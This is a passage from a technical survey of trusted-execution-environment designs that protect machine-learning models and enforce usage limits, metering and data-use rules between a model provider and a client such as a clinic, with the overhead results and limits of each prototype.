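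In their 2025 follow-up, Abdollahi and colleagues used better measuring tools and a wider range of models. They reserved one simulated processor core for the virtual machine, recorded the instructions it executed, and marked where each inference began and ended. They also allocated all the virtual machine's memory in advance, so that the inference measurements would exclude this one-time step. Each figure below is an average over 25 inferences, and the percentages are rounded down.

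| Model | Input | Size (MB) | Realm (millions of instructions) | Ordinary virtual machine (millions) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image | 9 | 105.9 | 87.8 | 20% |
| MobileNet | Image | 16 | 351.8 | 289.3 | 21% |
| ResNet18 | Image | 44 | 442.8 | 363.2 | 21% |
| Inception v3 | Image | 95 | 8,717.2 | 7,201.1 | 21% |
| VGG | Audio | 261 | 6,713.2 | 5,717.9 | 17% |
| GPT-2 | Text | 177 | 13,144.9 | 10,726.3 | 22% |
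| GPT-2 large | Text | 898 | 76,412.3 | 62,156.4 | 22% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | Text | 1,169 | 97,433.3 | 81,905.6 | 18% |

MobileNet appears in both studies, and its overhead fell from about 62% in the first to 21% in the second. The realm's instruction count fell only slightly, from 361.6 to 351.8 million. Most of the difference comes from the ordinary virtual machine, whose count rose from 222.2 to 289.3 million. That count was noisy in the first study, so the lower overhead is probably due more to better measurement than to faster software.

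For MobileNet, the model and the operating system around it executed almost the same number of instructions with and without the realm. Using the realm added 41 million instructions in the RMM, 5 million in the Secure Monitor, and only 2 million in the hypervisor. Moving data in and out of the realm had a higher percentage overhead than the computation but made up a tiny part of the total.

In the four settings that Abdollahi and colleagues measured, starting a realm took about 10 to 20 times as many instructions as starting an ordinary virtual machine.

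The overhead is modest and does not grow with the size of the model. But TinyLlama is a very small chat model, and all the models ran without a graphics processor (GPU), which larger models normally need. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a planned extension of CCA to let realms use GPUs securely. Their framework still relies on the trusted verifier, and they again describe the usage limits without testing them. The follow-up therefore provides more evidence about the overhead of protecting a model than about enforcing an agreement.

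### What hiding the model does for its training data

A provider may also want to protect the data it used to train the model. Suppose it trained the diagnostic model on X-rays from other hospitals. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular X-ray was among them, which could reveal that somebody was a patient at one of those hospitals. Such attacks work because models often respond differently to examples they were trained on.

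In the version that Abdollahi and colleagues tested, the attacker has a separate dataset that resembles the training data. The attacker trains a substitute model on it, then trains a classifier to distinguish the substitute's responses to examples it was trained on from its responses to new ones. The attacker then applies the classifier to the real model's responses. An attacker who can read the model's weights can give the classifier more information, such as how the weights would change if the model trained on a given example. If the model is in a realm, the attacker can only send it inputs and read its responses.

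Abdollahi and colleagues compared these two attackers on AlexNet and ResNet18, using three image datasets and three sizes of attacker's dataset. Without access to the weights, the attacker's success rate fell by an average of 12.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet18, which gives the paper's headline figure of 8.3%. (The nine ResNet18 differences in its table in fact average 4.8, which would raise the headline figure to 8.6.)

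The benefit of hiding the weights varied widely. In one case the attack's success rate dropped from 83.9% to 50%, but in 3 of the 18 comparisons the attacker did better without the weights. On average, the attacker limited to queries still succeeded about 64% of the time against AlexNet and 77% against ResNet18. A realm would therefore reduce this kind of leak but not stop it. The attacks ran on an ordinary server, so the experiment measured the benefit of hiding the weights but did not test whether a realm would hide them.

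### CCA hardware by late 2026

Researchers in both studies expected CCA to spread to phones and other small devices. As of early December 2026, no such device with CCA seems to have reached the market, although server chips with it have. Kishan (2026) reports in *Ignite 2026*, a November Microsoft blog post, that virtual machines on the company's Cobalt 200 processor are generally available in 14 regions, with 23 planned by the end of the year.

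A virtual machine can run on a chip with CCA without being a realm. When Microsoft announced the preview of these machines, it listed memory encryption among their security features but did not mention realms that customers could create. Support for running realms under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, was also unfinished in July 2026. It was still a series of 37 proposed changes, *arm64*, in its fifteenth version.

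Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) previews confidential computing on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin servers. Its planned demonstration runs a model with 397 billion parameters on four GPUs, which is a much more realistic size for a current model. Unlike GuaranTEE, the design treats the host's operating system as trusted, so a provider would have to check that whole system before sending a model to a customer who controlled it.

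Nobody appears to have repeated either study's measurements on hardware with CCA. The nearest attempt is *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025), which used a small Arm computer, the Radxa Rock 5B+. That computer lacks CCA, so the researchers ran OpenCCA, which imitates the realm world in software. This setup cannot protect a model, but it can measure times on a real processor. The researchers caution that the missing hardware could affect memory access and caching.

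One experiment tested whether two imitation realms could share one copy of a model without slowing it down. GPT-2 took an average of 13.4 seconds per inference both with and without sharing. No time was reported for GPT-2 in an ordinary virtual machine, so the result cannot be used to confirm or correct the 22% overhead figure from the simulator.

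## Prototypes that cap how often or how long a client may use a model

Siby and colleagues only suggested usage limits for GuaranTEE and never tested one on a client. Other researchers have worked out such limits in detail, and one team has tested a limit on a real device. These designs differ mainly in whether they keep the usage count in a file on the client's disk, in protected storage inside the client's device, or on a server.

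### A count sealed with the model

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to sell a model by the query while running it on the customer's own computer. At the time, Google charged $1.50 for 1,000 queries to its image-recognition service. To allow the same pricing offline, MLCapsule puts the model in an enclave (Intel's name for a TEE on a chip with SGX), and the enclave counts the queries.

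The clinic would first download the enclave's code from the provider. It would also need an ordinary program to start the enclave and pass data in and out, which it could write itself or get from somebody it trusts. Once the enclave has passed attestation, the provider sends it the encrypted model weights. The enclave then seals the weights, and the clinic keeps the sealed file on its disk. After this, the clinic never has to contact the provider again.

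For each X-ray, the ordinary program passes the sealed file and the image to the enclave. The enclave compares its counter with a threshold the provider fixed during set-up. If the clinic has inferences left, the enclave runs the model, adds one to the counter and returns the diagnosis. If not, it returns an error. SGX then left only about 90 megabytes of memory for the enclave's program, so the enclave can also load a large model one layer at a time.

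This scheme requires the clinic to buy a fixed block of inferences in advance. Hanzlik and colleagues also describe a variant for clients who would rather pay as they go. The clinic computes a cryptographic hash of the X-ray and sends only the hash to the provider, which signs it. The enclave runs the model only if it receives a valid signature for that X-ray. The hash has to be collision-resistant, so that the clinic cannot use one signature for two images, and discard most of the information in the image, so that the provider learns little from it. The provider can count its own signatures, so it no longer depends on a count that the clinic stores, but the clinic has to be online for every diagnosis.

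Hanzlik and colleagues prove that a client learns no more about the weights from MLCapsule than it could by querying the same model on the provider's server. They assume that nobody can forge an attestation and that the encryption hides its contents. Specifically, an attacker who picks two messages and sees one of them encrypted can do only negligibly better than guess which one it was.

The proof compares the real system with a simulation in which the client receives an encrypted zero instead of the weights, and the real model answers the client's queries from outside. To tell the two apart, the client would have to forge an attestation or break the encryption. The simulation contains no weights to steal, so the client cannot get them from the real system either.

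The theorem concerns secrecy and doesn't cover the quota, since the attacker may make as many queries as it has time for. It also allows the client to learn whatever it could learn from a server, and a client with enough queries can train a fairly good copy of a model on the answers. A quota makes this harder. The enclave can also run other checks before it answers. Hanzlik and colleagues tried checking a client's past queries for suspicious patterns, which took about 35 milliseconds per query with small images and 2.2 seconds with larger ones.

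On a desktop computer with SGX, the image-recognition model VGG-16 took an average of 1,145 milliseconds per image in the enclave and 736 outside it, so the enclave made it about 1.6 times slower. MobileNet took 427 milliseconds in the enclave and 197 outside, about 2.2 times slower. Unlike the CCA simulator, this test provided times on a real chip, but it measured only how much the enclave slows the model. Hanzlik and colleagues report no test of the counter.

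Hanzlik and colleagues used SGX, but they also warn that "the current SGX generation should not be used in practice", because other researchers had just published an attack that compromised SGX as a whole. They expected later hardware to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but no chip on sale at the time did.

MLCapsule also gives the clinic some protection. The clinic can search the enclave's code for any command that would send data to the provider and then run the model offline, but it would be doing the trusted verifier's job itself.

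### Keeping the count fresh

*TEE is not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that a TEE protects a program only while the program is running. The rest of the time, MLCapsule's counter is stored in a sealed file on the clinic's disk, and sealing alone cannot guarantee that the file is the latest version. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge this and refer to two kinds of remedy, hardware counters and groups of machines that keep track of each other's state.

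A hardware counter can only go up, and it keeps its value when the power is lost. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the sealed file. When it next loads a file, it compares the file's number with the counter, and an older file will have a lower number. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that using such a counter for every request is time-consuming. The delay would be noticeable on a busy server, though perhaps not at a clinic that takes a few dozen X-rays a day.

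That paper proposes that all clients of a remote service keep a shared record of its state, so they can tell if the server has reverted to an earlier state. This is useful to clients who distrust a server, but it would do little for the clinic's provider, because the machine and its only client both belong to the clinic.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) uses several machines with SGX, which help each other detect an old state. The paper shows that an attacker can defeat this system only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state, and that the system can be much faster than memory on a single machine. If the clinic owned all the machines, it could in principle reset them all, so the provider would presumably want some to be elsewhere. The clinic would then need a network connection to use the model. A provider that can insist on a connection could instead sign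 each query, as in MLCapsule's variant.

### Three inferences on a small device

Another option is to keep the count in storage that only the TEE can reach. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) does this on microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors found in sensors and appliances. Many microcontrollers have TrustZone-M, a version of TrustZone that also divides the device into a secure world and a normal world. The limit's main purpose is to stop a client from reconstructing the model by sending it many carefully chosen queries. The provider decides how many queries are safe.

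VECODI runs the model in a protected area of ordinary memory, which the secure world locks and unlocks. The secure world itself holds the keys, the usage limit and the count of uses. It doesn't run the model because it has only tens of kilobytes of memory, too little for most models, and because doing so would add a lot of code to the part of the device that everyone has to trust.

It does this through five functions: Provision, Authorize, Create, Execute and Destroy. Suppose the clinic buys a small heart monitor with a diagnostic model on it, and the provider allows three inferences.

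Provisioning happens in the factory or through a secure update. The provider puts its program and the partly encrypted model in the device's ordinary storage. The secure world records the provider's public key, the key that decrypts the model, and a hash that identifies the program and model. It also sets the count to 0.

Authorize sets the limit. The clinic asks for permission, and the provider signs a token that contains the clinic's public key, the number 3 and the hash. The clinic passes the token to the device. The secure world checks the provider's signature and records the clinic's key and the limit.

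To prepare the model during Create, the secure world recomputes the hash and stops if the program or the public part of the model has changed since Provision. It then locks the memory and decrypts the rest of the model into it.

Execute runs the model once. The clinic signs a request containing a number, which should be one more than the count of inferences so far. The secure world checks that the clinic signed the request, that the count is below the limit, and that the request's number is above the count. It then turns off interrupts, so that no other software can take over the processor halfway through, and lets the program read the sensor and run the model. Afterwards it locks the memory again and sets the count to the request's number.

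| Request | Number on it | Count before | Result | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | Model runs | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | Model runs | 2 |
| Second, sent again | 2 | 2 | Refused: the number is not above the count | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | Model runs | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 3 | Refused: the count has reached the limit | 3 |

The clinic gains nothing by skipping numbers. If it numbered its first request 3, the count would jump to 3 and the clinic would lose two inferences.

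Destroy erases the decrypted model and releases the memory. It does not change the count, so the clinic cannot get three more inferences by destroying the model and creating it again. Authorize does not reset the count either, so to sell the clinic three more inferences, the provider would sign a token with a limit of 6.

Kiri and colleagues built VECODI on a development board with a 110-megahertz processor and ran a 76-kilobyte image-recognition model on it. The protection raised the average inference time from 1,160.93 to 1,161.76 milliseconds, an increase of 0.07%. If the client also wants a signed proof that the right program and model produced the result, the signature takes another 230 milliseconds. Create takes about 77 milliseconds and Authorize 457, but the clinic would not need to repeat them for every inference.

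The secure world holds 95.64% less code, down from 34,865 lines in a design that runs the model there to 1,523. This matters without a trusted verifier because someone on each side could plausibly read 1,523 lines, and the code stays the same when the provider changes its model. The timing comparison is less direct. The full model did not fit in the secure world's memory, so Kiri and colleagues timed the unprotected version in the normal world.

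They also tested the limit by replaying an old request, sending a request after using up the allowance, and trying to pass off one model as another. The secure world refused all three. Attempts to read the protected weights or overwrite the program caused hardware faults. They tried each attack only once, and they designed both the system and the tests. This is still stronger evidence than GuaranTEE and MLCapsule offer, since those papers only describe a counter.

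VECODI avoids the freshness problem by assuming that the device has permanent storage that only the secure world can use. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the chip, even though the client holds the device. The provider chose to encrypt only the last three layers of the test model, about half of it, leaving the rest readable.

VECODI enforces the clinic's promise but not the provider's, because Kiri and colleagues assume that the provider is honest. They argue that it has no motive to steal the model, which it already has, or to forge the results, since it chose the model. But the clinic is worried about its patients' heart recordings, which the provider's program reads straight from the sensor. The program can also write to the device's ordinary memory, and the design doesn't restrict what it writes there. The signed proof lets an outsider check a result without seeing the recording,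 but it doesn't hide the recording from the provider's program.

### Why an end date needs a clock

A one-year license keeps running down while the machine is off, unlike a usage count, which changes only when the model runs. The TEE therefore needs a source for the date, and on the client's machine the date usually passes through software that the client controls.

*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) explains that SGX's trusted time source gives only a lower bound on the current time, because an attacker can delay its answers. If the enclave is told "June 30", it knows that June 30 has arrived, but not that it is still June 30. If the license ended that day, the enclave could not be sure that the clinic was still entitled to a diagnosis. *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) describes two further difficulties. The processor has a counter that ticks constantly, but the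 operating system or hypervisor can change the value that the enclave sees. The operating system can also pause an enclave for any length of time without the enclave's code noticing when it resumes.

Some systems keep time without an outside clock by dedicating one thread of the program to counting. Goltzsche and colleagues object that this occupies a whole processor core and has to be tuned for each type of hardware. The count also measures only how long the program has been running, so a provider could use it to sell 100 hours of computation but not a year of access. Even the 100-hour limit would hold only if the client could not restore an older running total between sessions.

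### Leases that the owner can revoke

If the TEE is online, a model's owner can end an agreement by sending a message instead of waiting for an expiry date. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, December 2025) describes a protocol for this called AegisProto. It is intended for organizations that want to rent out specialist knowledge, such as legal procedures or methods of financial analysis, without giving it away.

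The owner trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a large language model behaves. An operator runs the large model on ordinary GPUs and each owner's adapter in a separate TEE. The owner is in the same position as the provider in the clinic's case, except that it has to worry about both the operator and the clients.

Before loading anything, the owner and the operator agree on a plan that lists the permitted clients. Each entry can have an expiry time or a maximum number of requests, which Cai and colleagues call a lease. The TEE includes a hash of the plan in its attestation, so the owner and the clients can check that it is applying the plan they expect. The owner sends its adapter only after this check, encrypted with a key tied to both the TEE's software and the plan.

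To add or remove a client, the owner signs an update and sends it to the TEE. The TEE changes its table, issues a new attestation with the new hash, and refuses further requests from any client that was removed. The owner can also withdraw the adapter altogether, in which case the TEE overwrites the memory that held it and issues a last attestation with a special marker. If no marker arrives, the owner should assume that the erasure failed. The erasure code is part of the measured software, which is open source, so anybody can rebuild it and compare the hashes.

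Cai and colleagues timed the whole system on a server with an AMD processor and two GPUs. With GPT-2 Large, a request took an average of 12.0 seconds, compared with 7.1 on the GPU alone and 69.1 with the entire model in a TEE. With a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, the figures were 8.3, 5.2 and 86.2 seconds. The adapters were about as accurate as unprotected ones.

They do not report any test in which a lease expired or an allowance of requests ran out, or measure how long a revocation takes. They argue that the protocol is secure by comparing it qualitatively with two cryptographic alternatives. They also don't say where the TEE gets the time, which is as much a problem for a lease that expires on the operator's server as for a license on the clinic's machine. An explicit revocation does not need a clock, but the message has to reach the TEE, and the operator controls the network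 connection.

### Usage meters that both sides can trust

When the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can enforce the quota itself, but the client has to worry about whether the bill is accurate. Tople, Park and colleagues observe in *VeriCount* that cloud companies and their clients both have an incentive to misstate how much computing a client has used. A meter that only one side controls therefore will not settle a dispute between them.

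Alder and colleagues built S-FaaS for cloud services in which a customer uploads a small program, called a function, and pays for each run. Some runs last less than a second, so nobody can easily check the bill afterwards. The host might overstate the usage or run the function when no one has asked for it. The customer might upload a function that interferes with how its usage is measured.

S-FaaS puts the function and the meter in the same enclave. The enclave protects the meter from the host, and a sandbox inside the enclave protects it from the function. This prevents either party from interfering with the meter, as Schneider's results require of any monitor. The enclave signs a record of each run, which both sides can check. The record also contains a tag from the function, such as a hash of the user's access key, so the customer can tell a real request from one the host invented.

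The difficult part was measuring time on a machine with an untrusted operating system. The enclave runs the function on one thread and a timer on another. The timer counts in ticks of a fixed number of processor cycles and uses a hardware feature that cancels the current tick if the operating system interrupts the function. The timer then waits until the function resumes. It may miss some of the time the function was running, but it never counts time when the function was paused, so a host that interferes with either thread can only reduce its own bill.

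In tests with a Fibonacci function, the measured time rose in proportion to the work, as it should. When Alder and colleagues made the ticks very short, the meter under-reported the time because the checks between ticks took up a larger share of it. The network traffic count was correct in every test.

On five standard JavaScript programs, metering added an average of 5.3% to the running time, or 6.3% with encryption and a signed receipt. Both figures compare against the same programs in an enclave without a meter, so they exclude the overhead of the enclave itself. Starting a function took 2.1% longer from cold and 2.9% longer from warm. The warm-start difference may be noise, because it is only 6 milliseconds and individual measurements varied by more than 100 milliseconds. The meter adds about 731 lines of code, but both sides also have to trust the JavaScript interpreter that serves as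 the sandbox, which has about 65,000 lines.

AccTEE, a system by Goltzsche and colleagues, measures work instead of time. It runs programs inside an SGX enclave in WebAssembly, a format that works on many kinds of computer. It automatically adds code to each program to count the instructions it executes, so the same job should produce the same count on a fast machine and a slow one. Under per-second pricing, a host with a lower rate can cost more overall if its machines are slow. AccTEE also tracks memory and data transfers, and WebAssembly's isolation keeps the program from accessing the counters. In tests on volunteer computing, cloud functions and web pages that visitors pay for with computing power, the accounting added at most 10% overhead.

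*A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023) criticizes AccTEE for passing all input and output through custom JavaScript, which slows programs down, and for relying on a compiler whose output can make calls to the operating system, which weakens the sandbox. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, point out that AccTEE protects the owner of a program and the owner of a machine from each other, but not several parties who contribute code and data to the same program. It therefore would not protect the clinic and its provider from each other, because the provider's code and the clinic's X-rays would be in the same program.

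S-FaaS has a similar limitation. A user who pays for the computation can ask for the signed measurements, so a clinic could check its bill against them. But Alder and colleagues assume that users trust whoever wrote the function, because they chose to use it. The measurements can show how long the provider's model spent on an X-ray and how many bytes it sent, but not whether those bytes included a copy of the image.

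### Prepaid credits that do not identify the client

A provider that counts requests normally has to know who sent them, so over time it can build a detailed picture of each client. *ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal by Crapis and Buterin, tries to separate payment from identity. It is meant to let a client pay once and then make many requests to a hosted model, up to its balance, without the provider learning which requests came from the same client.

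The client deposits an amount D in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. It also chooses a secret key k and registers a hash of it. The client numbers its requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each may cost up to a maximum of C. If a request costs less than C, the provider returns a signed refund ticket for the difference. With request number i, the client sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the client is one of the registered depositors and that

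(i + 1) · C ≤ D + R

where R is the sum of its refunds so far. Suppose that the client deposits $100, the maximum cost is $1, and every request actually costs $0.20. Without refunds the client could make 100 requests. With a refund of $0.80 each time, it can make 496 before the proof fails.

The client might try to use the same number for two different requests. To prevent this, every request also has to include a value y = k + a·x, where x is a hash of the message and a is a hash of the secret key and the request number. The provider sees x and y but not k or a. One request gives it a single equation with two unknowns, which reveals neither. If the client uses a number twice, a stays the same and x changes, so the provider has two equations:

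a = (y₁ − y₂) / (x₁ − x₂), and k = y₁ − a·x₁

It can then calculate the secret key and claim the deposit. An honest client stays anonymous, and one that spends the same credit twice loses its deposit.

Crapis and Buterin also suggest a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a client breaks its terms of use, for instance by asking for help building a weapon. The provider cannot keep this deposit, so it gains nothing from a false accusation. The contract records each case publicly, but the provider alone decides what counts as a violation.

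In the discussion below the proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer who posts as omarespejel raised the main objection, which is that the provider can learn something about a request from the size of the refund, the length of the answer and the time it took to produce. Over many requests, the provider could use this information to work out which ones probably came from the same client, even if the cryptography worked perfectly. omarespejel also noted that the provider alone reports the actual cost. It could overstate the cost to pay smaller refunds, and a client could not dispute this without giving up its anonymity. The proposal has no meter like the one in S-FaaS to settle such disputes.

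The suggested remedy was to drop refunds and sell requests in a few fixed sizes, so that all requests of one size look alike on the bill. omarespejel estimated that clients would pay 20 to 40% extra for capacity they did not use. A later reply in *ZK API Usage Credits* put the overhead closer to a hundredfold, because the writer had to reserve more than $5 for requests that cost about a cent on average.

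Other replies described problems with the payments. The first deposit is public, so an observer can see who made it and may be able to match it to a new anonymous client that appears a few minutes later. A client might also use the service, then deliberately expose its own key to recover its deposit before the provider had collected its payment. One reader suggested locking the money for a time to allow for disputes. In an alternative version of the scheme, the provider could link a client's requests through an encrypted running total that the provider had signed, and Crapis changed the specification to fix this. Developers at the company Zeko have posted a demonstration without the anonymous rate limits and penalties, which they said would make it more complex and slow down the proofs.

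The provider can still read every request. If the clinic sent its X-rays this way, the provider could not tell from the payment which clinic sent them, but it could still copy them. One reply argued that the scheme would be worthwhile even if the provider linked 80% of a client's requests by their content and timing, because the other 20% would stay anonymous.

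## Prototypes that hold a provider's code to the agreed uses of data

A clinic that wants to enforce a diagnosis-only rule needs a control other than a quota or an end date, because neither limits what the provider's program does with an X-ray. Researchers have built several such controls that work without a trusted verifier. Someone usually still has to vet some software, but in most designs it is a public program that is the same for every client, rather than the provider's secret program.

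Most of these prototypes limit where an X-ray can go, which is easier than limiting what the program uses it for. Suppose the program runs in a TEE, can send its results only to the clinic, and loses everything else when it finishes. It might still break the rule by estimating the patient's age, which has nothing to do with diagnosing a fracture, but the provider would gain little because it would never see the estimate. The restriction also wouldn't stop the program from recommending a treatment that the provider sells, because the recommendation would reach the clinic as part of the permitted output. And the restriction weakens as soon as the provider receives anything back, such as a usage report, because the program could hide information about patients in it.

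### Code that the client can read and rebuild

If the provider publishes its source code, the clinic can look for leaks itself, as it could with MLCapsule's enclave code. But an attestation contains only a hash, and the clinic has to know that the hash came from the source code it read. This is hard to check because compilers often put details such as the time and the folder name into the finished program, so two people who compile the same source may get different files with different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who compiles the source gets an identical file.

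*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains that without reproducible builds, a user can tell that a TEE is running some fixed software but not which software. Instead of rebuilding the software itself, the clinic can rely on anyone it trusts to have done so, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. This spreads part of the trusted verifier's job over many people, but somebody still has to read the source and judge whether it is safe.

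Outsiders also can't rebuild the lowest layers of the system, such as the processor's own firmware, because the chip maker keeps their source code secret. Trask and colleagues consider this risk limited because every user of the chip has the same firmware, so the operator of one machine cannot alter it to target one victim.

Their own project had to deal with secret code. They wanted outside evaluators to test an AI model with secret questions. The model's owner had to be kept from seeing the questions, because it could train the model on them. The evaluators had to be kept from seeing the model. This is much like the clinic's problem, with test questions in place of X-rays.

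Their solution lets the owner hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations from open-source libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none of these operations can send data over a network. Software in the TEE confirms that the hidden parts use only listed functions. The evaluators read everything else, and the code runs only after both sides approve it.

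The pilot used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model with unused questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions. An earlier trial in 2024 used only GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

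The pilot did not meet the method's conditions. Gemini relies on some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all of the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The TEE's operating system is open source, but outsiders cannot reproduce the exact builds because the process uses private signing keys. A Google service also checked and signed the attestation. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google for much of the process, since it owned the model, ran the machine and vouched for the software.

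Trask and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA article, put the computing overhead at less than 5%. They say the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

If the code were fully open, a competent reader could find out where the program sends the clinic's X-rays and whether it does anything besides diagnosis, such as updating the model. The blacked-out version helps only with tracing where the X-rays go, because training a model and running one use many of the same basic operations. Even with open code, nobody can read the model's weights as they would read a program, because the weights are just numbers.

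### Sandboxes for code the client cannot see

In *Ryoan*, Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) assume that the client cannot see the provider's code and that the provider may have written it to steal data. The provider may also own the machine, so its program and operating system can work together to leak data. An ordinary TEE would not stop them. For example, the program could, without sending a message, reveal that a patient has a fracture by asking the operating system to read a file twice instead of once.

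Ryoan puts each program in a sandbox inside an SGX enclave. The enclave keeps the machine's owner out, and the sandbox keeps the program in. If the clinic sent its X-rays to a service built this way, the process would be as follows:

1. The clinic specifies a graph that shows which programs will handle an X-ray and where each may send its output. One program might clean up the image and pass it to another, which makes the diagnosis and returns it to the clinic.
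2. A master enclave starts a sandbox for each program and sets up encrypted connections between them.
3. Each sandbox inspects its program's machine code and rejects any that could reach outside the sandbox. The program can then prepare itself, for instance by loading its model.
4. The master enclave sends the clinic an attestation for every sandbox, and the clinic checks that the arrangement matches its graph.
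5. The clinic sends an X-ray. From then on, the program can't use the disk and can pass data only along the graph.
6. After the request, Ryoan clears the program's memory.

Ryoan also makes the size of the output depend only on the size of the input. Otherwise the program could return a long encrypted message for a fracture and a short one for a healthy bone, and the provider could learn the result without decrypting the message. To keep the program from signaling through the operating system, the sandbox handles most of the program's system requests itself.

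This rule is looser than Schneider's, which forbids a program from sending any messages after it reads a file, because here the program may still send its result to the clinic. A program in Ryoan could not leak the diagnosis through its update requests, because it could not contact the provider after receiving an X-ray.

Clearing all trace of each of the clinic's X-rays from memory before the next arrives prevents a model from learning from them. This blocks one forbidden use without anyone having to define a purpose. But the program also can't remember anything useful, so to compare an X-ray with the patient's previous one, the clinic would have to send both in the same request. Thijsman and colleagues also point out that Ryoan handles one user's data at a time and does not support long-running work on data from several parties.

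Ryoan does not address leaks through the hardware, such as patterns in how a program uses the processor's cache. The program could also signal a fracture by taking longer over the X-ray. Ryoan limits such signals to one per request but does not prevent them. Everyone has to trust both Ryoan and SGX.

Hunt and colleagues tested Ryoan on email filtering, health analysis, image processing and translation, using both SGX hardware and simulation. Liu, Meng and colleagues, who designed a competing system, describe Ryoan's overhead as huge in *Confidential Attestation* (2020), giving the example of about 100% on genetic data.

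TWINE, the system in *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX*, uses WebAssembly as the sandbox. A program reaches the network and the disk only through an interface that applies a security policy, which can restrict it to certain web addresses and folders. TWINE encrypts files before they leave the enclave. The attestation covers hashes of the sandbox, the policy and the program. The program's code can stay secret because the enclave can download it over an encrypted connection after passing attestation.

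The company Credora has used TWINE commercially to rate borrowers in cryptocurrency markets. Borrowers want to show lenders that they are creditworthy without revealing their trades. Credora's software reads the trades inside the enclave and calculates summary figures, such as total assets and the worst loss in a set of simulated market shocks. In TWINE, it ran at 0.7 to 1.17 times the speed of the original software.

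Credora's experience suggests that a sandbox in a TEE can be fast enough for real work, but it doesn't show that the sandbox would stop a dishonest provider. The paper assumes that the programs in TWINE are honest but curious, which normally means that they follow the rules while trying to learn what they can, whereas the clinic is worried about a program written to break the rules. The protection would also depend heavily on the policy, because the program could send an X-ray to the provider's update server if that server were on the list of permitted addresses.

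### A public program that checks the secret one

Somebody has to vet the sandbox, which can be a large program. Ryoan's sandbox is based on Google's Native Client, whose core library takes up about 19 megabytes. Liu and colleagues designed their system, CAT, to give clients less code to trust. Its public part has fewer than 2,000 lines of its own code and takes up 1.9 megabytes with the libraries it needs.

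CAT adapts proof-carrying code, in which the supplier sends a proof along with the program. Liu and colleagues say formal proofs would be impractical here because a proof can be 1,000 times as large as the program and an SGX enclave had little memory. CAT instead has the provider's compiler insert safety checks throughout the program, so the public part only has to confirm that the checks are there.

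In the clinic's case, the enclave would at first contain only the public program, which the clinic would verify through attestation. The provider would compile its diagnostic program with CAT's compiler. Before each instruction that writes to memory, the compiler adds a few instructions that stop the program if the address lies outside the enclave. The compiler also lists the allowed destinations for jumps that the program computes as it runs.

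The provider then sends the compiled program to the enclave in encrypted form. The public program follows every path through the code and rejects it if a check is missing or if a jump could skip one. Only code that passes can process an X-ray. The clinic does not have to trust the compiler, because the public program would reject code compiled without the checks.

CAT supports seven policies:

| Policy | What it requires |
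|---|---|
| P0 | Only approved kinds of message can enter or leave the enclave. Outgoing messages are in encrypted form, and the enclave can limit their length and number. |
| P1 | The program cannot write to memory outside the enclave. |
| P2 | The program cannot get around P1 by moving its stack, an area for temporary data, outside the enclave. |
| P3 | The program cannot change the data on which the enclave's own security depends. |
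| P4 | The program cannot change its own code while running. |
| P5 | The program cannot jump past the inserted checks. |
| P6 | The program stops if the operating system interrupts it too often, which may be a sign of a side-channel attack. |

The enclave's configuration enforces P0, and the inserted checks enforce the rest. P0 is the policy the clinic would adjust to its needs. If the model runs on the provider's server, the clinic can insist that results go only to the clinic. If it runs on the clinic's own machine, the clinic can allow the provider one short message. Liu and colleagues give the example of a drug company that searches a hospital's records for people who might join a trial. The hospital could allow the company a single bit, to learn whether there are any suitable patients, or a single byte, to learn how many.

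All seven policies concern leaks and the integrity of the checks. Liu and colleagues write that CAT is "not meant to inspect the functionalities of the target binary", meaning the provider's program. A program that estimated the patient's age instead of looking for a fracture would therefore pass. They suggest users could add policies about what a program does, but do not design one. CAT also supports only one user at a time and cannot stop every side channel.

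Liu and colleagues tested CAT on a computer with an Intel Xeon processor and SGX. In the abstract, they report an overhead of no more than 23%, but some of their results are higher. On nBench, a set of small standard tasks, the full set of checks added 5.4% to 39.8% to the running time. Without P6, the range was 0.3% to 25%.

The overhead was moderate in more realistic programs. Without P6, comparing two stretches of human DNA took about 22% longer for inputs of more than 500 bytes. Scoring people's credit with a small neural network took at most 20% longer, and a web server's average response time rose by 14.1% with P6 included. These figures are relative to the same programs running in an enclave without the checks, so they exclude the overhead of the enclave itself. The experiments measured speed and size. Liu and colleagues argue for security from the policies and do not report trying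 to get a malicious program past the checker.

### Rules that both sides fix in advance

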